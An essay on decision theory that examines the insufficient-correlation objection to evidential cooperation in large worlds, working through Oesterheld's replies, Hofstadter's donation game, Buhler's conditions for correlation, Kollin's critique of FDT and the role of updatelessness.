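# The insufficient-correlation objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds

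## How evidential cooperation works and where the objection strikes

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal in decision theory that an agent should promote the values of distant agents it can never affect, because doing so is evidence that similar agents promote its own values. Caspar Oesterheld (2017) set it out at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality. The insufficient-correlation objection is that distant agents decide too differently for one agent's choice to be evidence about another's. If that is right, an agent who follows ECL gives up some of what it values and has no reason to expect anything in return.

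The argument for ECL runs as follows:

1. The world holds very many agents beyond any causal reach.
2. Some of those agents care about what happens here, and their values differ from ours.
3. A choice made here to help distant values is evidence that some of those agents choose to help ours.
4. Agents can often help one another's values at little cost to their own.
5. So an agent who wants its own values to do well across the whole world should cooperate.

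Oesterheld uses "multiverse" broadly, for any physical theory on which there are many agents, including one with a single, spatially infinite universe. He adds that someone only 50 per cent confident in such a world should still lean towards acting as if it were real, since a decision matters more where more agents correlate with it. This doesn't work for every value system, because someone who cares about average welfare may have more influence in a small world. The premise about caring rules out agents who care only about their own mental states or their own neighbourhood, because nothing we do here could benefit them.

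The gains come from differences in circumstances. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can add 1 unit to her own values, or 100 units to the values of others by building a society of happy people who make art and do science. Another agent, elsewhere, cares about art and interesting things, has plenty of both, and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. Each does far better by her own values if both help. Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their values, a "compromise utility function". But neither agent can observe, reward or punish the other, so each has a reason to help only if the third premise holds, that one choice is evidence about the other.

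### Playing against a copy

The standard test case for this kind of reasoning is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The one-shot version has no later rounds, so players can't build a reputation or retaliate.

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, and both decide deterministically in exactly the same circumstances. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Her act has no effect on the copy's choice, so she treats that choice as given and defects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news, including what it indicates about things it does not cause. Because the two cannot choose differently, learning that she cooperates would also tell her that the copy does, so she cooperates.

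Distance makes no difference to this. Leslie (1991) imagined having an exact double in the other half of the universe, so that he could get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He called this "quasi-causing" and held that it is as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done.

Many philosophers resist the evidential argument for cooperating. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis argued that the prisoners' dilemma is the same puzzle as Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller, visible sum behind. Lewis thought that defecting, which he called "ratting", was rational. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of professional philosophers would take both the box and the visible sum, as causal decision theorists advise, and about 20 per cent would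 take only the box.

People on the causal side of that dispute usually reject ECL before considering how strong any correlation is. The insufficient-correlation objection is in one way more awkward for ECL, because even people who would cooperate with a copy of themselves can raise it. They accept that evidence about distant choices can be a reason to act, but doubt that there is enough of it.

### How much evidence is enough

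A donation game illustrates what "enough" correlation means. In *Metamagical Themas*, Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that he ran by letter with twenty friends. Oesterheld simplified it into this game. Twenty players each answer C or D without communicating. A player who answers C gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, and a player who answers D gets $5 herself. Each player cares only about her own bank balance.

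If all twenty cooperate, each receives 19 × $2 = $38. If all defect, each receives $5. A lone defector among cooperators receives $43, and a lone cooperator among defectors receives nothing. The causal case for defecting is entirely that a player receives $5 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do.

For the evidential case, let *p* be the probability that any given other player cooperates if she cooperates, and *q* the probability that the other player cooperates if she defects. Cooperating brings her an expected $38*p*. Defecting brings her $5 + $38*q*. She should cooperate when

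38*p* > 5 + 38*q*, or equivalently 19 × 2 × (*p* − *q*) > 5.

Her evidential influence on another player, written Δ, is the difference *p* − *q*, where *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates given that she does, and *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates given that she does not. In this game Δ must exceed 5/38, or about 0.13.

Whether she should cooperate depends on Δ, not on the general level of cooperation. If her cooperating would move her estimate for each of the others from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, Δ is 0.15 and she should cooperate, even though she expects most of them to defect. If it would move her estimate from 80 to 90 per cent, Δ is 0.10 and she should defect, even though she expects most of them to cooperate. Oesterheld does the same calculation for two players and finds that the gift must be worth more to its recipient than its cost to the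 giver divided by Δ. If each player is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the gift must be worth more than five thirds of its cost.

Δ is a matter of rational credence, not observed frequency, as Oesterheld states explicitly. If two similar agents made the same decision every time anyone observed them, the data would show no correlation, because neither choice ever varied. Yet someone who did not know what either would do, and then saw one cooperate, should become more confident that the other will too. In this debate, "correlation" means this evidential link, a non-zero Δ, and counting how often two agents have agreed is not enough to determine its size.

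### From copies to strangers

Δ is 1 for exact copies. Oesterheld then considers players who differ in small ways, such as having forgotten a childhood memory, being better at basketball, or receiving the letter in Arial rather than Times New Roman. These differences don't affect the reasoning that leads to C or D, so Δ stays close to 1. It falls as the differences accumulate and begin to affect that reasoning. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, and the dollar figures follow from them.

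| The other nineteen players | *p* | *q* | Δ | Expected from C | Expected from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | $38.00 | $5.00 |
| Near-copies | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | $36.10 | $6.90 |
| People who reason in a broadly similar way | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | $22.80 | $20.20 |
| Strangers | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | $19.76 | $23.24 |

The case for cooperating holds even when agents are fairly dissimilar, but it fails if they are too dissimilar. How similar real agents are in the relevant sense depends on why their decisions would correlate at all, and Hofstadter offered two quite different reasons.

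One source of correlation is common rationality. Two students who divide 507 by 13 without any contact both get 39, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. Hofstadter thought reasoning was like that. If the prisoner's dilemma has a rational answer, it is the same for every rational player, so the only possible outcomes are that all cooperate or all defect, and each player prefers that all cooperate. He called players who reason this way, and who rely on one another to do so, superrational.

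Hofstadter also argues that people are alike. They feel much the same pressures when facing a hard choice, though they weigh them somewhat differently, which is why a television network can project an election from a few early counties. When five of his first seven respondents defected and two cooperated, he thought it fair to project about fourteen defectors and six cooperators for the whole group.

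The final count was fourteen to six. This is discouraging as a test of common rationality, because he had picked clever people and given them all the same letter, yet they split. He later wished that the letter had stressed the players' rationality more. The result is harder to interpret as a test of similarity, since a split vote is compatible with each choice being some evidence about the others. A textbook Bayesian calculation illustrates the size of the effect. If a player considers every possible share of cooperators equally likely and regards herself as a typical member of the group, her probability that any other player cooperates is two thirds if she cooperates and one third if she defects. Δ is then 1/3, comfortably enough for cooperation in the donation game. If she had first heard the seven early replies, the same calculation would give a Δ of 1/10, and she should defect.

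Oesterheld relies mostly on similarity between agents' decision procedures, meaning how they get from beliefs and values to a choice. He finds arguments from similarity more rigorous than arguments from common rationality, and easier to apply when no authority vouches for everyone's rationality, as with distant civilisations. Appealing to common rationality is also difficult because competent decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational, as the survey figures show. He treats common rationality as the special case in which correlation is perfect.

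Basing the correlation on similarity rather than common rationality leaves ECL more open to the insufficient-correlation objection. If common rationality were enough, Δ would be 1 for every rational agent, however alien, and the objection would have little force. Similarity comes in degrees, so the case for ECL depends on how similar distant agents are. Oesterheld doubts that decision procedures are often as alike in practice as the thought experiments assume, and says that even if he received Hofstadter's letter, he would not regard his own decision as determining the others' with near certainty. He thinks the idea has little application on Earth, where the agents are comparatively few and can usually reward or punish each other in the ordinary way.

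### Three versions of the objection

The donation game treats all the other players alike. Distant agents differ, both in how much a given choice reveals about them and in how much they could do for the chooser's values. If Δᵢ is the chooser's evidential influence on agent *i*, *b*ᵢ is what that agent's cooperation would be worth to her, and *c* is what she gives up by cooperating, then she should cooperate when

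*b*₁Δ₁ + *b*₂Δ₂ + *b*₃Δ₃ + … > *c*.

Adding the terms this way assumes that the benefit of one agent's help does not depend on what the other agents do. Oesterheld considers this a natural assumption for agents who never interact, though it fails for some values, such as a concern for average welfare. Premise 3 of the argument for ECL amounts to claiming that enough of the Δs are positive and that those belong to agents whose help is worth having. There are three ways to deny the premise.

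The plainest version of the objection is that Δ is close to zero for almost every distant agent. On this view, minds that evolved on other planets, with other histories and habits of thought, would have almost nothing to do with a human being's decision. How close Δ is to zero matters because the sum has a vast number of terms. Oesterheld's reply appeals to that number, so an objector has to argue that Δ is exactly zero for nearly everyone, or at least too small for the number of agents to make up for it.

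Another objector might grant that Δ is appreciable for some agents but say that these are all near-copies. The donation game hides this possibility by stipulating that even a perfect copy cares about a different bank account. The values relevant to ECL are not usually tied to a person in that way. A near-copy of the suffering reducer also wants less suffering everywhere, so she promotes her counterpart's values by pursuing her own, and the two have nothing to trade. On this view, *b*ᵢ is zero or negative wherever Δᵢ is large. It can be negative because an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that others with the same values are also spending less on those values, which counts in favour of defecting, as Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil point out in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*. Oesterheld anticipated the near-copy version of the objection in 2017. In *Why Evidential Cooperation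 in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) has since defended a weaker version, in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't.

The remaining version of the objection is that some agents may correlate negatively with the chooser, so that her cooperating makes their cooperation *less* likely. Oesterheld raises this worry, though he does not find it convincing, and illustrates it with an example. Suppose someone thinks that about 0.1 per cent of the evolved agents who have considered the question cooperate, and then learns that one agent, picked at random, does. They would naturally raise their estimate slightly, but if that agent correlated negatively with the others, they should lower it slightly instead. The objection does not require most agents to be like this. Negative correlations offset positive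 ones, and a larger world multiplies both, so the number of agents supports cooperation only if there are already grounds for thinking that the positive correlations outweigh the negative.

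## Oesterheld's reply: many weak correlations among those who reason about cooperation

Oesterheld concedes much of the objection. He expects that most agents in the multiverse don't correlate with us at all on whether to cooperate, because most of them have probably never come across the idea. But he replies that the remaining agents are numerous enough for weak correlations to suffice.

### Acting for a reason

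Which agents remain depends on the reason for acting, because Oesterheld concludes that acting for some reason tells you nothing about agents who don't know or care about that reason. Suppose that Anna wounds her right arm and bandages it with her left. A few days later Bob wounds his left arm. Someone who had seen only Anna's case would expect Bob to bandage his left arm, rather than his right arm or Anna. Anna knows that she applied the bandage to stop the bleeding, so her act gives her no reason to think that people generally bandage things.

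Likewise, someone who cooperates because of the argument for ECL learns nothing about agents who have never heard the argument or who reject it. Oesterheld imagines a donation game against nineteen people who make fun of superrationality at every opportunity, and thinks cooperating with them on superrational grounds would be fruitless.

Cheating also fails under this rule. Dennis would do best if everyone cooperated except him, so he might try to adopt the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players don't care about Dennis's name, but they share his wish to be the exception, so his reasoning is evidence that Dana will make an exception for Dana.

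A supporter of ECL can't easily give this rule up, because it also protects EDT from a standard complaint. In an example Oesterheld takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, but only because one gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Gum itself protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate among carriers of the gene from 99 to 89 per cent. EDT seems to advise against gum, since chewing is evidence of having the gene. Oesterheld answers that the gene plausibly works by making people want gum. Someone who has read the research and abstains because of EDT is acting for a different reason, so her abstaining may be no evidence about her genes. Anyone who relies on this defence must also accept that the rule narrows the evidence for cooperation in ECL.

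### A billion weak links

Oesterheld supposes, for the sake of argument, that 99.99 per cent of agents don't correlate with us at all. If the other 0.01 per cent number a billion, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate (Δ = 0.01), we should expect 10 million more cooperators. Δ is zero for the remaining agents, who number about ten trillion. They are free riders, who may benefit from our cooperation even though it is no evidence that they will help us. Oesterheld says this doesn't matter, because only the agents who correlate with us count.

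Large elections are a more familiar case of many weak correlations. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes a voter in New Jersey whose candidate has well over a 99 per cent chance of carrying the state. Her vote will almost certainly not change the result. But people who resemble her in the ways that lead people to vote also live in closely contested states. Her voting is some evidence that they will vote too, so her candidate is more likely to win nationally given that she votes. Empirical support for such links comes from political scientists, who have found that voting decisions correlate strongly within demographic groups, and from psychologists, who have found that people estimate how common a response is more accurately when asked how they would respond themselves.

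Nobody has comparable data about distant civilisations, and Oesterheld's one percentage point is a stipulation. The Bayesian calculation already applied to Hofstadter's game gives a Δ of that size, exactly 1/100 for each remaining member, when a chooser has first learned how 97 members of the group decided. We have seen no distant agents decide, so by this calculation our Δ could be larger. Oesterheld describes such ignorance as "evidential power", since a chooser's own decision gives her less evidence about other people's decisions once she has good information about them. But the calculation assumes that she is a typical member of the group, which proponents of the objection deny.

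### What the number of agents can't do

Oesterheld's own worked example of the gains from cooperation reveals a limit to the appeal to numbers. He takes *n* agents whose decisions match perfectly. Each can either produce *c* for her own values or produce *b* for each of *k* agents, whom she picks at random from the group. If everyone helps, each agent has *n* potential helpers, and each helper picks her with probability *k*/*n*. She can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb*, so cooperating is better when

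*kb* > *c*.

The size of the group no longer matters, because a larger group contains more helpers but also more agents for them to help. If Δ is less than 1, the condition for a large group becomes *k*Δ*b* > *c*. When each act of help benefits one agent and Δ is 0.01, *b* must be more than a hundred times *c*, whether the group has a million members or a billion. Free riders also matter here if the helpers can't tell them from cooperators, because free riders then receive most of the help.

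The number of agents does matter when one act benefits many of them at once, as a vote does. Values that concern the whole world often work like this, since relieving suffering anywhere serves everyone who wants less of it. But many agents then share the chooser's own values too, and the more of them there are, the more those values are likely to lose when these agents cooperate along with her.

Suppose that several value systems are equally common, and that each agent can either add *c* to her own or add *b* to one of the others, picked at random. Let Δ(different) be the chooser's evidential influence on an agent with different values, and Δ(same) her influence on an agent who shares hers. If both are positive and the population is large enough, she should cooperate when

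*b* × Δ(different) > *c* × Δ(same).

Enlarging the population multiplies an agent's expected gains and losses from cooperating by the same factor. If she has ten times as much influence on those who share her values as on those whose help she wants, help must benefit the recipient's values more than ten times as much as it sets back the helper's, however many agents there are. A vast population can therefore make up for correlations that are weak with everyone, but not for correlations that are much weaker with the agents whose help she wants.

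### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Oesterheld thinks this argument usually bears only a superficial resemblance to Pascal's mugging, though both multiply a very small number by a very large one. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of his honesty seems to justify handing over your wallet, but you will almost certainly get nothing. Oesterheld instead compares ECL to a box of a million balls, each of which independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls, even though any given ball is probably not blue.

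The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* distinguishes having a definite but slight influence on every agent from having a small chance of influencing each one. Slight influences simply add up. With small chances, the outcome depends on whether they are independent. Suppose that each of a billion agents has an independent 1 per cent chance of deciding exactly as the chooser does, and is otherwise unrelated to her. The number who match her will almost certainly fall within about 10,000 of 10 million. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all billion match her and a 99 per cent chance that none do. The expected number is still 10 million, but her sacrifice will very probably achieve nothing. If the chance were much smaller than 1 per cent, this would be a Pascal's mugging.

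Oesterheld's condition differs slightly in requiring that the other agents' decisions be mostly independent of one another. They can't be wholly independent, because agents who match the chooser also match each other. If a billion agents did decide independently, and all were equally likely to cooperate, the chooser's Δ could average at most one over the square root of a billion, or about 0.00003. That would mean about 32,000 extra cooperators, not 10 million. The FAQ's version avoids this problem because it requires independence in whether each agent is linked to the chooser, not in what each agent decides.

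The FAQ dismisses the all-or-none case as unlikely, except for someone who is very confident in causal decision theory. This seems too quick, because whether taking ECL seriously is enough to make two agents' decisions correlate is largely a single question, and the answer affects all billion agents. Someone who gives "yes" a 20 per cent chance, and who thinks that otherwise only near-copies correlate, has an 80 per cent chance of influencing none of the agents she hopes to trade with. Adding more agents doesn't lower that figure. A 20 per cent chance is too high for this to be a Pascal's mugging, and she may still do well to cooperate, but she can't have the near certainty of the blue-ball example.

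She also cannot easily refuse the gamble out of caution if Wilkinson (2022) is right. Wilkinson argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that, on plausible empirical assumptions, EDT requires people to go by expected value alone when making moral decisions.

The Pascal's mugging objection is stronger against people who doubt EDT itself. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is much more confident in causal decision theory than in EDT should still act on EDT, because more is at stake if EDT is true. The FAQ accepts the objection where someone is nearly certain of causal decision theory and cooperates only because of this wager. It defends ECL by saying that such certainty is unjustified.

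### Negative correlations

This argument assumes that the influences are positive. Oesterheld grants that some agents may reason much as we do and then do the opposite of what they conclude, but he expects them to be rare because evolution would be unlikely to favor this.

He also considers whether agents would deliberately make themselves negatively correlated with others, so that they could defect while everyone else cooperates. To do the opposite of what distant agents do, they would apparently have to find out what those agents decide, and they would be committing themselves to cooperate whenever the others defect. They would also gain nothing, because an agent who doesn't correlate with the others can simply defect, and one who correlates positively has to expect the others to modify themselves too.

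Oesterheld adds a mathematical argument. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so even three agents can't all be opposed to one another. For larger groups he uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Between two agents who each either cooperate (1) or defect (0), it lies between −1/4 and 1/4. The variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative. It equals the *n* individual variances, each at most 1/4, plus the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Those covariances must therefore add up to at least −*n*/4, so their average is at least

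−1/(4(*n* − 1)).

An average agent's covariances with everyone else thus add up to at least −1/4, however large the group, but they can add up to as much as (*n* − 1)/4, or about 250 million with a billion agents. In terms of Δ, if everyone is equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's cooperation can't lower the expected number of other cooperators by more than one. Oesterheld suggests that it may be prudent to act as if positive correlations predominate, since we would otherwise have so little influence. He adds that the details, and whether the argument works at all, depend on the probabilities we assign to the possible covariances.

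An average can hide a person who differs from everyone else. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of ten people, one of whom always chooses differently from the other nine. Each of the nine agrees with eight people and disagrees with one. So one person can be opposed to everyone else, even though most people can't be opposed to most others. Oesterheld allows for this by assuming that we have no reason to think we are that person.

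A more serious gap appears if the population divides into two equal camps, and everyone makes the same choice as her own camp and the opposite choice from the other. The average covariance is then exactly −1/(4(*n* − 1)), the lowest possible. If the camps differed in their values, an agent who cooperated would learn that the agents whose help she wanted would all defect. The bound can't exclude this case, because her agreement with her own camp offsets her opposition to the other in the average.

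It is hard to see why real agents would divide in this way. Elections are a closer example, since whatever motivates one candidate's supporters to vote may also motivate the other's. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* acknowledges this possibility but argues that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, and notes that many collective problems have no large opposing camp. The second point applies better to ECL. Few agents seem to have a motive to defect just because others find cooperation reasonable, which is a better reason for optimism than the bound on the average.

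### From a shared argument to a shared decision

Oesterheld answers the suggestion that we correlate only with near-copies by arguing that a very wide range of minds can use the same decision theory. For example, two agents can both use EDT but have different values and estimate conditional probabilities differently. There is no agreed formal theory of how agents should decide, so he says only that he is sceptical of the objection.

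The reply shows that agents unlike us can use the same decision theory, but not that they will decide as we do. Under EDT, an agent's estimates of conditional probabilities determine whether she cooperates. Someone who estimates her influence on others at 0.001 may defect where someone who estimates it at 0.1 would cooperate, even if both accept the argument for superrationality.

Under Oesterheld's rule about reasons, our cooperating for the sake of ECL is evidence only about agents who know and care about it, so familiarity with that argument is necessary for correlation. His calculation with a billion agents works only if familiarity is also much closer to sufficient. He gets his 99.99 per cent by noting that many agents probably don't know about superrationality, and then treats the rest as correlated with us.

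Oesterheld's terminology makes the step easy to miss. He calls an agent "superrational" if her decision correlates with ours, but he also applies the word to groups whose members use similar decision algorithms and take superrational reasoning into account. He acknowledges that this second use glosses over the individual correlations. If "superrational" means "correlated with us", we correlate with superrational agents by definition, but he needs to show that there are many of them. A large universe probably does contain many agents who are superrational in the sense of taking this reasoning seriously, but then he needs to show that we correlate with them.

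The FAQ acknowledges that the two groups may not be the same. Agents who practise ECL might form clusters and have influence only within their own. Some might also know too much to influence us. If a distant superintelligence already knows what we do, our decision may be fixed from its point of view.

None of this defeats the reply by itself. If only one in a thousand of Oesterheld's billion reasoners correlated with us, still by one percentage point, we could expect 10,000 more cooperators, which might be plenty where one act benefits many agents. But it matters which agents don't correlate with us. If they are a random selection, the reply still holds, with less margin. If the agents who do correlate with us mostly share our values already, even an enormous number of them gives us little reason to cooperate.

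## What it takes for two agents' decisions to correlate

Accepting the argument for ECL doesn't guarantee that two agents will decide alike, since they may disagree about how strongly others correlate with them. Jim Buhler (2022), in *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, asks how similar two agents have to be, and in what respects. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If Bob is Alice's exact copy, EDT tells her to cooperate. When he isn't, Buhler thinks their decisions correlate only if three conditions hold:

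1. Their decision theories are compatible, meaning roughly that both allow for superrational cooperation or neither does.
2. They process evidence alike, so that similar evidence leads them to similar beliefs, and neither can change this unilaterally.
3. They have seen compatible evidence.

Suppose someone tells a causal decision theorist and an evidential one that their decisions correlate. The evidential one cooperates and the causal one defects anyway, so the information was wrong. The other two conditions are included because two followers of EDT can also decide differently, if one believes that their decisions correlate and the other doesn't.

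Alice doesn't need to be sure that the conditions hold. How confident she has to be depends on the payoffs, and Buhler covers the general case in an *Appendix*. Suppose the payoffs are those above, and Alice thinks that Bob is either certain to match her choice or will decide independently. If she expects an independent Bob to defect, she should cooperate when she gives the first possibility a probability above one third. If she expects an independent Bob to cooperate, the threshold is one half.

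In a comment on Buhler's post, one reader doubted that the second and third conditions were necessary. The reader argued that Alice and Bob should cooperate if they happen to arrive at the same beliefs, including the belief that they share their beliefs and their way of deciding, even if they processed different evidence in different ways. Buhler replied with a case in which Bob cooperates no matter what. Alice may believe that their decisions depend on each other, and given that belief she should cooperate, but she is mistaken, because Bob would have cooperated even if she had defected.

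The reader was asking what Alice should do given her beliefs, and Buhler was asking whether her beliefs are true. The reader seems right on the first question, since Δ depends on credence and EDT doesn't require two agents to reach their beliefs in the same way. But Alice needs some reason to think that Bob's beliefs match hers, and the reader granted that in practice this will usually require similar thinking and similar evidence. Buhler's conditions are more plausible as a description of the evidence Alice should look for than as a definition of correlation.

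### The same person on another day

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Buhler argues that agents rarely meet these conditions and that correlation is fragile even between two versions of one person. Alice, for example, might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood, or on the status and voice of whoever presents it. Buhler wrote the piece in 2023 and later published it with a warning that it might not reflect his current views.

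He uses himself as an example. On an ambitious day, he would start by assuming that another agent's decision doesn't correlate with his, look for reasons to revise that assumption, and then calculate whether to cooperate. On a lazier day, he would consider the assumption too secure to be worth checking, and defect. Even on the ambitious day, the result would depend on which conditions for correlation he had thought of, and conversations with a colleague had strongly influenced those.

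This is a good argument against expecting strong correlations, but it is much less effective against weak ones. Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, whereas Δ comes in degrees. Suppose that two agents each follow a common line of reasoning one time in ten, and otherwise decide on a whim, with even odds. Both follow the reasoning one time in a hundred. If they have no idea beforehand where it leads, Δ is 0.01, the figure that Oesterheld stipulates for his billion agents. The noise from moods moves Δ towards zero without making it zero. The argument would be much more damaging if distant agents had no line of reasoning in common.

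Two supporters of superrationality once disagreed in an online discussion about whether thinking superrationally is enough to make two agents' decisions correlate. The first thought it was, though the correlation would be imperfect, and would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with anyone who endorsed superrationality. The second also fully endorsed superrationality but would defect against the first, because they didn't believe the two of them correlated. The second asked how this could fail to prove that shared superrationality is insufficient.

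The supporters' disagreement proves that shared superrationality doesn't guarantee the same choice, just as the split among Hofstadter's invitees counted against the same claim about common rationality. But a single disagreement is compatible with a Δ well above zero. The first supporter answered by narrowing the group to "superrational cooperators", who know about superrationality and want the gains from trade. This doesn't help much, because the second supporter could meet both conditions and still defect.

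A related worry appears in a comment under the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. Two agents may be alike until only one starts reasoning about ECL, and that reasoning may then break the correlation it relies on. So the similarity has to extend to their current reasoning, including the step where each takes the similarity into account.

### Learning too much

Once the first supporter hears that the second will defect, the first's choice is no longer evidence about the second's. Oesterheld illustrates the general problem with a case he calls the Devious postal worker. A player in the donation game writes C on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker has read answers to these games for years and can predict them almost perfectly. He tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect and one will cooperate, then offers her the chance to change her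 answer.

She can expect $2 if she cooperates and $7 if she defects. Her choice gives her almost no evidence about the others beyond what she already has from the prediction, so the evidential case for cooperating is gone. Later she realises that the postal worker has told the other players much the same thing, and that they defected for the same reason. Good news would have had the same effect, since a player who hears that everyone else is cooperating also gains $5 by defecting. Each player benefits from using the information, but when they all use it, they each get a few dollars instead of a possible $38.

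For ECL, this means that studying distant civilisations could destroy the influence that makes cooperating with them worthwhile. Not all evidence has this effect. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* distinguishes evidence that predictably leads agents to estimate very small correlations from evidence that can raise or lower the estimate but doesn't shrink it on average. The postal worker's prediction is clearly evidence of the first kind.

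Oesterheld's answer is updatelessness, which means choosing the policy you would have committed to before learning certain facts. He explains it with another case, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

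0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

After the coin has landed tails, paying only costs you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because paying was the better policy. In the same way, an updateless player ignores the postal worker and sends in her C. If the others correlate with her, the fact that she is updateless is evidence that they are too, so she should have expected a better prediction from the start.

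This reply works only if the players' decisions were already correlated before the postal worker spoke. It also requires agents to be updateless when they decide. Oesterheld thinks that someone who had reasoned correctly about decision theory all along would cooperate without having made a specific commitment. He relies on the benefits of committing in advance, and concedes that the other justifications for updatelessness are less obvious and not well established. According to the FAQ, anyone who works on ECL will probably have to grapple with updatelessness or with the question of when to stop learning about other civilisations.

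### Estimates that nobody can check

If Δ is a matter of credence, two well-informed agents may give it different values. Disagreements about ordinary facts tend to shrink as evidence comes in, but this one might not. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment to cooperate and wants to predict Bob's response. She can't simulate him completely, so she uses rules of thumb learned from predicting other minds and programs. She predicts that he would respond badly, so she drops the idea. Using his own rules of thumb, which are just as good at predicting everything the two of them can check, Bob concludes that he would have reciprocated.

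Neither of them discovers a mistake, because Alice predicted what would happen if she made the commitment, and she never made it. They could keep missing opportunities like this indefinitely, even as both became excellent mathematicians. In ECL, even a prediction whose condition is met can't be checked, because nobody here will ever see what the distant agents did.

Oesterheld is more optimistic that there are right answers. He suspects that no simple principle determines which decisions correlate, and that answering this would take a full solution to decision theory and to the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself. Such a solution would probably depend on the agent's prior probabilities, but he still thinks it makes more sense to speak of a correct one.

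Agents might also converge for practical reasons. If a few rules of thumb are by far the most efficient way to predict how minds and programs behave, capable reasoners everywhere may adopt them and so agree about cases none of them has tested. Almost any competent predictor would conclude that its near-copy will do what it does. It is less clear that they would all agree about how a human's choice bears on the choice of someone with a completely different psychology. Agents who can observe one another could experiment by cooperating occasionally, but this doesn't help when nobody sees the results.

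Still, the agents don't need to agree exactly. If cooperation is worthwhile whenever Δ exceeds 0.01, an agent that estimates 0.05 and one that estimates 0.2 both have reason to cooperate. Unresolvable disagreement matters when it puts their estimates on opposite sides of the threshold, and with weak correlations their estimates may well be close to it.

### The same algorithm, or one like it

Besides EDT, people also hope to justify ECL under functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as though she were setting the output of her decision algorithm wherever it runs. An exact copy runs the same algorithm, so an FDT agent cooperates with it. Sylvester Kollin (2022) argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that she may not cooperate with agents who are merely similar to her.

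Kollin points out that real agents can't follow an ideal decision theory perfectly. They take shortcuts, and two agents with different amounts of computing power will probably take different ones. They then run different algorithms, so setting the output of one doesn't set the output of the other. If FDT counts only what an algorithm's output determines, the agent should treat the other's choice as given and defect. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in defence of FDT, describes an agent who cooperates with a twin running "a close approximation" of her algorithm, but Kollin finds no explanation in it of why a close approximation would be enough.

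Kollin argues that even if two agents both follow the ideal theory exactly in easy problems, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, and take shortcuts only in hard ones, they would need to draw the line between easy and hard in exactly the same place to have the same algorithm. Each algorithm is in effect a complete table of what to do in every situation, so a single different entry makes it a different algorithm. Both agents might happen to take exactly the same shortcuts, but there are so many to choose from that he thinks the chance is too small to help.

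His remedy is to use ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does. Both agents are trying to approximate the same ideal, so learning that one concludes it should cooperate is evidence that the other does too, just as one student's answer to a sum is evidence about another's. This doesn't guarantee cooperation either. The agents may be too limited to take the correlation into account, or may have started from different principles and never converged.

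One reader of Kollin's post objected that he took the boundaries between algorithms too seriously. On this view, an agent's model of which computations her choice affects is a practical tool. Different agents can draw it up differently, and the history of an agent's software doesn't determine it. A defender of FDT could then treat two similar procedures as one. That seems reasonable, but it requires an account of how similar they need to be, and according to the FAQ, FDT has no clear formalisation that settles this. Kollin's argument doesn't undermine the evidential case for ECL, but it suggests that agents who follow FDT strictly might defect and so count among the free riders.

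### Agreeing on something more abstract

Distant agents also differ in what they can do. The FAQ gives an example in which another agent can either keep $1 or pay it so that we receive $10, while we can send them any sum we like. It isn't obvious how much we would have to send for our choice to correspond to their paying. If they could also give us $1 at no cost to themselves, we might regard that as the least they could do, while they regarded it as a favour. The FAQ mentions unpublished work arguing that such differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

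Its own response is to move the correlation to a more abstract choice. An agent can commit herself to doing her best, from then on, for the combined values of everyone she cooperates with in this way. Someone who could relieve suffering and someone who could build a museum have different concrete options, but both can make this commitment, and each one's making it may be evidence that the other does. The FAQ's optimism rests mainly on three assumptions:

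1. The commitment is natural enough for many different agents to think of it.
2. Agents are able to commit themselves in this way.
3. They are all in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to do so.

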